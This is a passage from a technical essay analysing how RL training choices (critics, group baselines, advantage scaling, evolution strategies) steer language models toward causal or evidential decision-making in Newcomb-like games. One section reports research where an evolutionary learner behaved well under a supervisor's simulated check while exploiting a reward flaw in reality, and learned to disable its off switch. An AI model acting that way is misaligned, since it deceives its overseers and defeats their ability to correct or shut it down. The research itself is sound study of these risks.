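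The critic's effect on training depends on how the update uses it. Suppose the learner currently one-boxes half the time. If the critic's estimates *replace* the observed rewards, the average step is 0.25 × (8.2 − 6.8) = +0.35, which moves the learner towards one-boxing.

The critic doesn't change the average update if it is used only as a control variate, with a correction that adds back what subtracting its estimate removes on average. With fresh samples from the current policy, the observed rewards contribute −1.25 to the average step, subtracting the critic's estimate contributes −0.35, and the correction adds 0.35. The average step is therefore −1.25, the same as with no critic. An out-of-date critic can still make the update noisier.

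A learner that follows the critic towards one-boxing also changes the data that the critic learns from. If the 90% policy keeps adding trials, the 10% policy's share of the data shrinks, and once it falls below about 17%, the critic again assigns a higher value to two-boxing. The preference for one-boxing therefore lasts only while the data includes enough trials from a sufficiently different earlier policy.

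### A critic that partly replaces the reward

PPO often uses its critic in a way between these extremes. The standard formula, *generalised advantage estimation*, combines the observed reward with the critic's predictions from later in the text, and a setting called λ controls the balance. At λ = 1 (and with no discounting of later rewards), the later predictions cancel out and the critic serves only as a baseline. At lower values, the critic's predictions partly replace the observed reward.

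Suppose a model states its choice and then writes n more tokens before the reward arrives. After the choice, an out-of-date critic predicts 8.2 or 6.8, and it doesn't change its prediction while the model finishes the text. The observed reward then gets a weight of λⁿ in the advantage of the choice, and the critic's prediction gets the rest. For a model that currently one-boxes half the time, the average step is

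0.35 − 1.60 λⁿ

With λ = 0.95, a common setting, this favours two-boxing if fewer than 30 tokens follow the choice and one-boxing otherwise. An explanation after the answer could therefore reverse the direction of training, even though it doesn't affect the reward. A critic that was accurate for the current policy would predict 5 and 10 instead, and the average step would be −1.25 for any λ.

This example requires a critic that has learned from very different policies, or a prize much larger than the temptation. But critics in asynchronous training do lag behind the current policy. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, point out that this lag biases the critic towards the older policy, and that earlier work on asynchronous language model training corrected the policy's update but not this bias. Their method corrects both, and they report that it stays stable when the data are 50 updates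 old.

The preference for one-boxing comes from which policies made the choice, so correcting a critic for what the model would now write *after* the choice wouldn't remove it. Removing it would require weighting by the probability of the choice itself, or conditioning the critic on the policy it is evaluating.

### Evaluators that see only the action

The critic in this example is a special case of an evaluator that scores actions by their expected outcomes. In his paper on approval-directed agents, Oesterheld analyses an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer. The overseer can estimate payoffs with an ordinary conditional expectation, which treats the action as evidence about everything else, as EDT does, or with a causal expectation, which treats the action as though someone had set it from outside, as CDT does. The agent also follows either CDT or EDT when it predicts its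 score.

Which decision theory determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer observes. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might be right 90% of the time, with the traditional dollar amounts. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the score is that amount under both scoring methods, so the agent's own decision theory determines what it does.

Suppose instead that the overseer sees only the action, because the money goes somewhere neither of them can observe. An overseer who uses conditional expectations scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. These scores are fixed in advance, so even a CDT agent one-boxes to get the higher one. An overseer who uses causal expectations scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

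An overseer who accepts CDT agrees that the conditional expectation is the most accurate estimate of what the agent has earned, but she doesn't think anyone should use it to make choices. She must therefore either give scores she considers inaccurate or train the agent to choose in a way she considers irrational.

The mixed batch can be used to compute both conditional and causal scores. The conditional scores are 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing. The causal scores, which hold the mix of full and empty boxes fixed at half and half, are 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. Weighting the trials by importance ratios produces the causal scores, so this correction, which engineers introduced to handle stale data, also turns an evidential evaluator into a causal one.

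Oesterheld's proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which theory describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms. In REINFORCE, if the scores stay fixed and depend only on the action, they have no policy term, so the update moves towards whichever action the evaluator prefers. Oesterheld notes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail must have her assign scores before she sees the outcome. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning.

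### Adding noise to the weights

Several recent methods deliberately create a mixture of policies. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) adds random noise to a language model's weights before the model generates answers, in order to encourage exploration. A perturbed model follows a consistently different approach for a whole answer, whereas extra randomness in each word tends to produce scattered changes.

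C3PO, one of the methods in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), draws each group of answers from several independently perturbed models and uses the average of the whole group as the baseline. In Newcomb's problem, this pooled baseline would keep the between-policy part if each predictor responded to the perturbed model in front of her and the update used a common score function without importance ratios.

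Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability of one-boxing, and random changes to its log-odds of one-boxing produce the pooled policies. With the payoffs in the Newcomb table, the pooled update would favour one-boxing only if those changes had a standard deviation of at least about 2.7. A change of one standard deviation would then move the probability of one-boxing from 50% to about 94% or 6%. With the traditional prizes, a standard deviation of about 0.06 would be enough.

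In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin must also share the perturbation, as a commenter on the Kimi note pointed out. If each perturbed model plays against a random member of the whole group, they all face the same average opponent, and the more cooperative ones get less reward. The between-policy part then becomes negative, and pooling strengthens the push towards defection. The commenter suggested a reward in which a simulated copy cooperates with the same probability as the perturbed model, so that more cooperative weights would again be paired with more cooperative partners.

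### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* make the comparison between policies the whole basis of learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One update works as follows:

1. Make a set of copies of the model and add different random noise to each copy's weights.
2. Give each copy a reward for its answers.
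3. Subtract the average reward of all the copies and divide by the spread.
4. Move the original weights in the direction of each copy's noise, in proportion to its adjusted reward.

The update measures how reward varies with the weights, without using the score function of any action. Anything that depends on the weights can therefore contribute, including the environment's response. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the expected direction of the update, because the noise added to the weights has a mean of zero.

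Qiu and colleagues had the perturbed models always pick the most likely next token, so that every difference in reward came from the weights. On a given prompt, each copy would either always one-box or always two-box, so all the variance would be between policies. If each copy faced a predictor who had studied that copy, the one-boxers would earn 10 and the two-boxers 5.

Evolution strategies recover the policy term only if the environment responds to each perturbed policy rather than to the original model. Suppose the original model one-boxes 50% of the time, and two perturbed copies do so 60% and 40% of the time. If the predictor responds to each copy, the 60% copy earns 8 on average and the 40% copy earns 7, so the update favours one-boxing. If she responds to the original model, she fills the box half the time for both copies. The 60% copy then earns 7 and the 40% copy earns 8, so the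 update favours two-boxing.

In a simulator, engineers can arrange this by giving an agent and its copy identical perturbations, as another commenter on the Kimi note proposed. It is harder when the environment responds to a reputation. Other drivers who have learned what to expect from a company's cars won't notice that one car is running slightly different weights. A carmaker that tested perturbed policies on individual cars would still be training its cars to exploit those drivers' existing expectations.

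One participant in the same discussion thought that identical perturbations would produce only EDT. Another replied with Parfit's hitchhiker, where EDT recommends refusing to pay after the rescue but evolution strategies should learn to pay. The second seems right. If the driver rescues an agent with the same probability p that it would pay, the agent's average return is p(10 − p), which rises until p = 1. Evolution strategies compare whole-episode returns, so they favour a policy of paying even though payment brings no benefit after the rescue.

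Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that evolution strategies are practical for some language tasks. They tested the method on Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With only 30 perturbed copies per update, it raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 20.1% for PPO and 32.5% for the better of two GRPO versions. But nothing in Countdown responds to the model's policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether evolution strategies one-box.

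### Learners whose actions someone else changes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested an evolutionary method in environments that respond to the policy. In their model, the agent submits a policy, and the environment may carry out different actions from the ones the policy chooses. The change can depend on the whole policy.

One test used three options that paid 1, 0 and −1. The environment favoured whichever options the policy made unlikely, so an agent that always asked for the best option got it only about 2% of the time. The final policies averaged:

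| Method | Probability of asking for the 1, the 0 and the −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary method | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | +0.55 |
| Q-learning and two versions of SARSA | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

The evolutionary method learned to select mainly the worst option, because selecting it made the best one more likely to happen. The value-based methods learned correctly that the first option gives the highest reward when it happens, and they kept selecting it. REINFORCE performed worst, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

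Part of the explanation may be that the actions carried out don't come from the policy whose score function REINFORCE uses. The baseline term then no longer averages to zero, so the baseline can affect which policy training settles on. With no baseline, the average update moves the policy towards always asking for the first option, whereas subtracting the average reward makes it settle at asking for the first option about two-thirds of the time and the second about one-third. Neither calculation reproduces the reported mix, but they show that a baseline can change the result even with one policy, if something else selects the actions.

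A learner that takes the environment's response into account isn't necessarily safer. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and stopped it if it exploited the flaw there. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping it. The evolutionary method learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

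This happened in all 100 training runs, although the evolutionary method needed far more data. In a separate test, the evolutionary method also learned to disable its off switch, while Q-learning didn't. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable in such cases, even though it earns less reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The same ability that lets a method benefit from a predictor's response also lets it fool an inspector.

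### Playing against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are half those in the twin table, minus 0.5. Cooperating causes a higher reward in the next round, but the researchers wanted agents that ignored this benefit, so they trained them to maximise only the current round's reward.

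Plain REINFORCE learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and the inner learning algorithm stayed the same.

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the cooperation. The first is that selection over several rounds can reward an agent for benefits that arrive later, but this can't explain why cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round. The second is a correlation between policies and circumstances. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so it probably faces a cooperative opponent. This is the between-policy part of the covariance, except that it acts through replacing whole learners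 instead of through a pooled baseline.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, supports this explanation. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one faces a different learner's previous move. Cooperators then no longer meet more cooperation than defectors do, and the same is true of perturbed models if the predictor responds to their shared centre. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and selection after every round.

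Cooperation was more fragile with Q-learning. The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of mutual defection and started it in a cooperative state. With this setup, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and cooperation was just as persistent in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

The Q-learner estimated each action's value by averaging all its past rewards, so its estimates pooled data from every policy it had followed. In the runs that mostly cooperated, the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed almost equal, which probably kept the agent switching between them. When it began to defect, the first defection earned a high reward, but later ones were played against its own earlier defections and lowered the estimate for defecting again. These runs don't conflict with Bell and colleagues'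 theorem, because the policy never settled.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed which users stayed and what they liked. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping didn't help. They think it is unsuitable here because the user groups in different copies of the environment become less alike, so the best recommendations for one copy may not suit another.

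### Choosing among policies with a model

An agent can also evaluate whole policies without trying them, if it has a model of how the environment responds. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built small agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models can't fully describe the world. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses, evaluates each candidate policy under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

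In Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb problem, the transparent box holds a reward of 1 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Raising p therefore changes the average reward at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α exceeds 0.55. The agents one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

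The agent one-boxes here because p goes into the formulas for both the predictor's behaviour and its own. The worst-case rule has no effect, since the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which leaves only one hypothesis and reduces the calculation to an ordinary average. An ordinary expected-reward maximiser that compared policies with the same model would make the same choice. The agent had nothing to learn in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how a learner would acquire such a model from data from a single policy.

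## What do group baselines do when the samples play against each other?

A baseline can distort the update if the samples affect one another's rewards, even when all the data come from one policy. This is a practical concern for language models because their training often compares each sample's reward with those of others drawn for the same prompt, and letting those samples play each other simulates a game against a copy of the model with little extra computation.

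### How group baselines work

PPO's critic takes a lot of memory and compute. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) notes that PPO typically loads up to four models: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The experiments in that paper sampled 64 answers per question. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which we set aside for now.

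Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The *leave-one-out* baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues use, compares each answer with the average of the other answers. The correct answer then gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1/3, which are the same advantages multiplied by 4/3. In a group of n, this factor is always n/(n − 1), so the choice between the two baselines only changes the step size.

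The leave-one-out baseline adds no bias here, because the model draws the other answers separately and their rewards don't depend on this one. That argument fails when the answers are moves in a shared game, because each answer then affects the others' rewards.

### Groups that all make the same choice

If two samples play the twin prisoner's dilemma against each other and make the same choice, both rewards equal the group average, so the update is zero even though mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. This zero update does not by itself explain why training drifts towards defection.

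We can test that with a policy that cooperates 90% of the time and groups of two samples. The table gives the average step per sample, where a positive step is towards cooperation. In the first pair of columns, each sample plays its own separately drawn copy of the policy from outside the group. In the second pair, the two samples play each other.

| Group | Frequency | Outside opponents, no baseline | Outside opponents, leave-one-out | Each other, no baseline | Each other, leave-one-out |
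|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 81% | +0.08 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| One of each | 18% | −0.77 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −1.50 |
| Both defect | 1% | −1.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.27 |

When the samples play against outside opponents, the baseline removes the update from groups where both samples make the same choice, but it doesn't change the average update, as the cancellation proof implies.

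But when the samples play each other, the baseline triples the average step towards defection. The zeros are in the same places as before, so they can't be the cause.

### An average that includes the opponent

This happens because each sample's action changes its opponent's reward, which is part of the baseline. If one sample switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. The group average falls by 0.5, so the defector's advantage rises by 1.5 instead of 1.

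When n samples all play each other and each receives its average payoff, defecting still gains a sample 1 and costs the others 2 in total. This lowers the group average by 1/n, so the incentive to defect, measured against that average, is 1 + 1/n. The incentive is 1.5 for n = 2 and about 1.06 for n = 16.

The same reasoning works for any action. If it gains the sample u and gives the rest of the group v in total, the group average rises by (u + v)/n, so the update reinforces the action by

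u − (u + v)/n

Comparing 1 + 1/n with 1 slightly understates the distortion, because GRPO's average always causes some harmless shrinkage. With outside opponents, v is zero and the rule gives only 1 − 1/n. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this shrinkage. It reinforces the action by u − v/(n − 1), so the incentive to defect is 3 for n = 2 and 1.13 for n = 16, compared with 1 with outside opponents.

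In the twin dilemma, REINFORCE already moves towards defection. The bias from the group baseline doesn't change that direction but speeds up the move towards defection, much as a larger step size would.

### When the sign flips

Now suppose an action called *helping* gains the sample 0.5 and gives its opponent 2. If both help, each gets 2.5, and if neither does, both get nothing. CDT recommends helping because it gains the sample 0.5 whatever the opponent does. EDT and the policy-level theories also recommend it, so there is no dilemma.

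In a group of two, the rule gives 0.5 − 2.5/2 = −0.75. When only one sample helps, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 2, so the helper is below average and the update makes helping less common. If a policy starts out helping 90% of the time, its average reward would fall from 2.25 towards zero.

The sign flips whenever v is more than n − 1 times u. In this example, helping gets no average push in a group of five and is reinforced by 0.34 in a group of 16. Harmful actions show the opposite pattern. An action that lowers the sample's reward by 0.5 and its opponent's by 2 is reinforced by 0.75 in a group of two. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* made this point informally and wrote that models rewarded for beating their peers will defect and "in fact try to hurt them".

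I don't think "causal" is the right name for this bias. It happens to favour the same choice as CDT in the twin dilemma, but it rewards relative success, and CDT gives no reason to sacrifice 0.5 to make someone else worse off.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general version of this result for any reward that treats a sample's groupmates symmetrically. Ignoring step size, the methods differ only in the weight they give to an action's effect on others:

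| Update | What it reinforces | Cooperating in the twin dilemma, n = 2 | Helping, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of average reward | u + v | +1 | +2.5 |
| REINFORCE with an independent baseline | u | −1 | +0.5 |
| Group baseline (leave-one-out scale) | u − v/(n − 1) | −3 | −1.5 |

The v in the first row is the policy term. For copies, it equals an action's effect on the others. REINFORCE leaves this term out, while a group baseline includes a fraction of it with the wrong sign. The fraction shrinks as the group grows, so GRPO approaches REINFORCE rather than the true gradient.

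Gao and colleagues compare the result to a zero-sum tournament, and to biological models in which selection in small populations favours spite. Someone in the Kimi discussion had also suggested that the model was playing a zero-sum game. Advantages measured from a group average always sum to zero, even when the samples are separate attempts at a maths problem, where no attempt can gain by making the others fail. The comparison to a tournament holds only if the samples can affect each other.

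If samples in the same group can play each other, an agent that cared only about its advantage would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Two copies that both cooperate get an advantage of zero, and so do two that both defect. Every shared policy has an average advantage of zero, so a policy-level reasoner has no reason to cooperate.

Gao and colleagues mostly study rewards for varied answers rather than games. A sample loses reward for repeating another answer in its group. A repeat reduces both samples' rewards by the same amount, so u = v, and in a group of two the rule gives u − 2u/2 = 0, which removes the penalty. They tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, as they had predicted, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected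 method reduced it to 0.08.

### Choosing who plays whom

The Kimi note uses a round robin, scoring each sample by its average payoff against the other members of its group. A footnote discusses alternatives, which differ in both noise and bias.

One option is to pair group members at random. The average incentive is the same as in a round robin, since a defector still gains 1 and lowers its groupmates' total payoff by 2, but the result depends on the draw. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, one of the three possible draws pairs the cooperators with each other. They then get 1 each while the defectors get 0, so the update reinforces cooperation. In the other two draws, the cooperators get −1 each and the defectors get 2.

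A round robin removes this source of noise. The note proves that defectors then never score below cooperators in the same group. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. If k of the n samples cooperate, a defector's total over its n − 1 matches exceeds a cooperator's by

k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)

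None of these terms can be negative in a prisoner's dilemma. With the twin payoffs, the lead is n + 1 for any mix of actions, or (n + 1)/(n − 1) per match. The per-match lead equals the leave-one-out incentive, which is 3 for n = 2 and 1.13 for n = 16.

The middle term shows where the excess comes from. No sample plays itself, so a cooperator faces one fewer cooperator than a defector does. If we also scored each sample against its own action, everyone would face the same opponents and the lead per match would be exactly 1. (This works for the twin payoffs because defecting gains the same amount against either move. It isn't a general cure.)

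A third option is to score each sample against a second group from the same policy. A sample's action then has no effect on the rewards in its baseline, which removes the bias. This needn't require extra samples, since an engineer could split 16 samples into two groups of eight, play the groups against each other, and use each group's average reward as its baseline.

The last option is a frozen opponent, such as an earlier version of the model. This also removes the bias, but it changes the problem, because a frozen opponent doesn't change when the policy does. Against a frozen copy that cooperates 90% of the time, always defecting is the best policy and earns 1.8, up from 0.9. If the engineer then replaces the frozen copy with the new model, the reward drops to zero. In the main method of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025),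 the opponent is sometimes the current model and sometimes a stored past version.

| Opponent | Effect of defecting on the rest of the group | Incentive to defect, group average (n = 2, n = 16) | Incentive to defect, leave-one-out (n = 2, n = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One groupmate, paired at random | −2 | 1.5, 1.06 | 3, 1.13 |
| Every groupmate (round robin) | −2 | 1.5, 1.06 | 3, 1.13 |
| A second group | 0 | 0.5, 0.94 | 1, 1 |
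| A frozen opponent | 0 | 0.5, 0.94 | 1, 1 |

According to the note's footnote, these choices affect only the speed and stability of learning. That seems right for the note's own payoffs and groups of 16, but it would be wrong for the helping game in groups of two, where a round robin trains the model not to help and a second group trains it to help.

### Separate baselines for each player

Some self-play systems avoid the problem for an unrelated reason. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker. It groups the players' game records by role instead of pooling them, because the first player in tic-tac-toe can expect to do better than the second. *SPIRAL* (2025) also gives each role its own baseline.

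Averaging the first players' and second players' rewards separately takes the opponent's reward out of the baseline. If eight pairs play the twin dilemma and we pool all 16 rewards, the incentive to defect is 1 + 1/16. With separate averages, it is 1 − 1/8, which differs from 1 only by the harmless shrinkage. The split matters less in zero-sum games, where v = −u, because the rule then gives u and beating the opponent is the objective anyway.

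Pooling roles can still fail in a zero-sum game if a single answer plays both roles. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses a set-up where each answer proposes a strategy for both players and earns r in one role and −r in the other. The group average is exactly zero, and one reward raises the probability of the text as much as the other lowers it, so the model learns nothing from the game, however many samples it draws.

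### Grouping whole games by seed

Ordinary group baselines are also hard to use in long games. They require several sampled replies to the same conversation at every turn, and the conversations differ after the first few moves. Piche and colleagues compare whole games instead. They start several games from the same random seed, so that each has the same cards or item values, and let the players' choices vary. If Alice and Bob play K such games, Alice's advantage at a given turn is her return from that turn onwards minus her average return from the same turn onwards in the other K − 1 games.

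This baseline doesn't share the relative-success bias. Alice's move affects Bob's reward in the same game, but her baseline doesn't include Bob's reward, and her move can't affect the other games. The average also leaves out her own game, so there is no shrinkage. Relative scoring therefore can't explain why Piche and colleagues' models learn to defect under this baseline.

The comparison gets noisier as a game goes on. By the eighth round, Bob may have turned hostile in one game and stayed friendly in another, and that difference will affect Alice's advantage whatever she does next. But the history was fixed before she moved, so it adds noise without bias.

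The seed must fix only the environment's randomness. If it also fixed the model's own sampling, all K games would be identical and every advantage would be zero. In a game whose environment has no randomness, such as their iterated prisoner's dilemma, the seed makes no difference, so all the games in a batch can form one group.

### Why rewarding the team is different

A reply in the Kimi discussion suggests reinforcing each sample by its team's total reward to get good average performance in self-play. In the twin dilemma, this adds the missing policy term, as summing rewards did for the underwater robots, which learned to make repairs as a result.

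Adding the partner's payoff changes the training objective, so it would be misleading to call it a better baseline. A valid baseline contributes nothing on average, but this term contributes v, which reverses the direction of training. The sampled action is now scored on the pair's total payoff, and CDT also recommends cooperating under that objective. A model trained this way may therefore learn to cooperate without learning anything about copies or correlation.

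Team reward and policy-level reasoning can lead to different choices when the partner isn't a copy. Team reward favours cooperating even with an opponent who always defects, because cooperating still raises the pair's total reward by 1. A policy-level reasoner concerned with its own payoff would defect against such an opponent. Piche and colleagues found that defectors easily exploited agents trained on summed rewards.

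A team total doesn't always favour cooperation either. Some of the Kimi environments raised the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. If the other payoffs stayed the same, a cooperator and a defector together earn 9, while two cooperators together earn 2. The best shared policy is then to cooperate about 56% of the time, which earns each player an average of 2.5.

Team reward also needs a suitable baseline. If every member of a group receives the group's total, all the rewards are equal and every GRPO advantage is zero. One solution is to compare several teams. With eight pairs, each scored by its own total, the incentive to cooperate is 7/8. Gao and colleagues' corrected method, Team-GRPO, works within a single group by comparing the group's average reward with what it would have been without each sample. In a round robin of four with two cooperators, the average is 0.5.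 It would be 1/3 without one of the cooperators and 2/3 without one of the defectors, so cooperators get a positive advantage and defectors a negative one.

None of this carries over to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has no payoff in the table and so there is no team total to reward. An engineer could give the predictor a payoff of 10 whenever the agent one-boxes, but that amounts to rewarding the agent for one-boxing.

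## Do rescaling and clipping the advantage change the pressure?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also uses PPO's clipping rule to limit how far an update can move the policy. Neither the division nor the clipping is a subtraction, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't cover them.

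### Three ways to scale an advantage

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards (the square root of their variance) discards the overall size of the differences between rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of three answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The answers in the first group differ far more in quality, but after division both groups have advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

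Some methods divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which usually covers many prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against dividing at all, and its variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group average.

In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to a fixed value for each prompt. Dividing by it multiplies the prompt's average update by a positive constant, which keeps the direction but changes how much the prompt counts relative to others. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves have a small standard deviation, so they gain weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids it by using the same number for every prompt.

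Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives a question that the model solves 5% of the time about 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. They applied the formula to one model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. Very easy and very hard problems (solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time) contributed 24.7% of the total gradient with division, compared with 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the answers to such problems often all get the same reward and produce no update.

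Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length. That division gives each token of a short answer more weight than each token of a long one. Because length depends on the sampled answer, the division can stop a baseline from cancelling out of the average update. If a critic underestimates every reward by the same amount, the error normally adds nothing to the average update, but with length division it favours whichever action has the shorter answers. Liu and colleagues found length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

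### Newcomb's problem with its original stakes

Suppose the stakes are the original $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the policy one-boxes half the time. The size of the $1,000 gain from two-boxing after division depends on whether the samples in a group share a prediction.

If each sample has its own prediction, about half the boxes are full. Rewards are then close to either zero or a million, with a standard deviation of about 500,000. Dividing by this standard deviation reduces the gain from two-boxing from 1,000 to 0.002.

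If the predictor instead makes one draw for the whole group, every sample faces the same box. An engineer might well arrange this, since comparing samples under identical conditions reduces noise. Half the samples then get $1,000 more than the others, so the standard deviation is 500 and the rescaled gain is 1,000/500, or 2, which is a thousand times as large as before.

Sharing a prediction doesn't affect the average step unless the advantage is divided. Sharing makes the group average work like the earlier box-aware baseline, so the $1,000 is the only difference left. Division then magnifies that difference.

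Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can have the same effect, depending on the order of the steps. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions. One subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other first subtracts each group's average, then divides by the standard deviation of what remains across the batch. The table gives the gain from two-boxing for a large batch that contains only this problem, divided into large groups.

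| Method | Separate predictions | One prediction per group |
|---|---|---|
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Group average, group standard deviation | 0.002 | 2 |
| Batch average, batch standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Group average, then batch standard deviation | 0.002 | 2 |

The gain is positive in every row, so all four methods train towards two-boxing.

### One two-boxer among fifteen one-boxers

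Suppose 16 samples face the same full box, and only one takes both boxes. It gets $1,001,000 and the others get $1,000,000. The group average is $1,000,062.50, so the two-boxer is $937.50 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about $242, gives the two-boxer an advantage of about 3.9 and each one-boxer about −0.26.

If the transparent box held one cent instead, the two-boxer's advantage would still be √15 (about 3.9), the highest possible in a group of 16. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this shrinks the advantage noticeably only if the gain is about as small as the constant.

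This can happen even when each sample faces its own prediction. If the policy one-boxes 99% of the time, all 16 boxes are full in about 85% of groups. Group division then gives an average step of about −0.03 (towards two-boxing), which is more than 300 times larger than the step of −0.0001 we get when we divide by the batch's standard deviation.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a single correct answer among 16 gets the same √15 advantage. They worry that lucky guesses get as large an advantage as sound reasoning. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits changes in probability, not the size of the advantage.

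The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so amplification from that division can't explain its results. With the standard payoffs and the experiment's groups of 16, dividing would have raised a lone defector's advantage from 1.06 to 3.87, but a defector's advantage in an evenly split group only from 0.57 to 1.

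### Small groups can reverse the direction

In a small group, an unusually high or low reward noticeably increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so large deviations shrink more than small ones. Hu and colleagues prove that this biases the advantage. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards, for which a sample with an above-average reward still has a positive advantage on average. If rewards are skewed, the bias can reverse the direction of the average update.

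In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. Suppose the predictor tracks the action itself and is right 60% of the time. With the original stakes, one-boxing averages $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. When one sample one-boxes and the other two-boxes, the one-boxer gets more only if its opaque box is full and the two-boxer's is empty, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the other 64%, the two-boxer gets the +1. Training therefore favours two-boxing, even though one-boxing earns almost $200,000 more on average.

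Without division, the same pairs would train the policy to one-box. For groups of two, division reverses the direction of training whenever the predictor's accuracy is between 50.05% and about 71%. For groups of 16, with a predictor that is 60% accurate and a policy that one-boxes half the time, the average update again favours one-boxing.

### When scaling changes the final policy

If a model trains on one problem in large groups, dividing the advantage affects only the speed of learning. In Newcomb's problem with separate draws, the average step favours two-boxing with or without the division. Optimisers such as Adam also largely cancel any scale factor that applies equally to every prompt.

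Bay and Yearick similarly argue that, on maths problems, GRPO and Dr. GRPO share an endpoint, where the model solves every problem, but approach it differently. In a simulation of 6,000 problems, each with its own parameter, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps with division by the standard deviation, and 0.88 without it.

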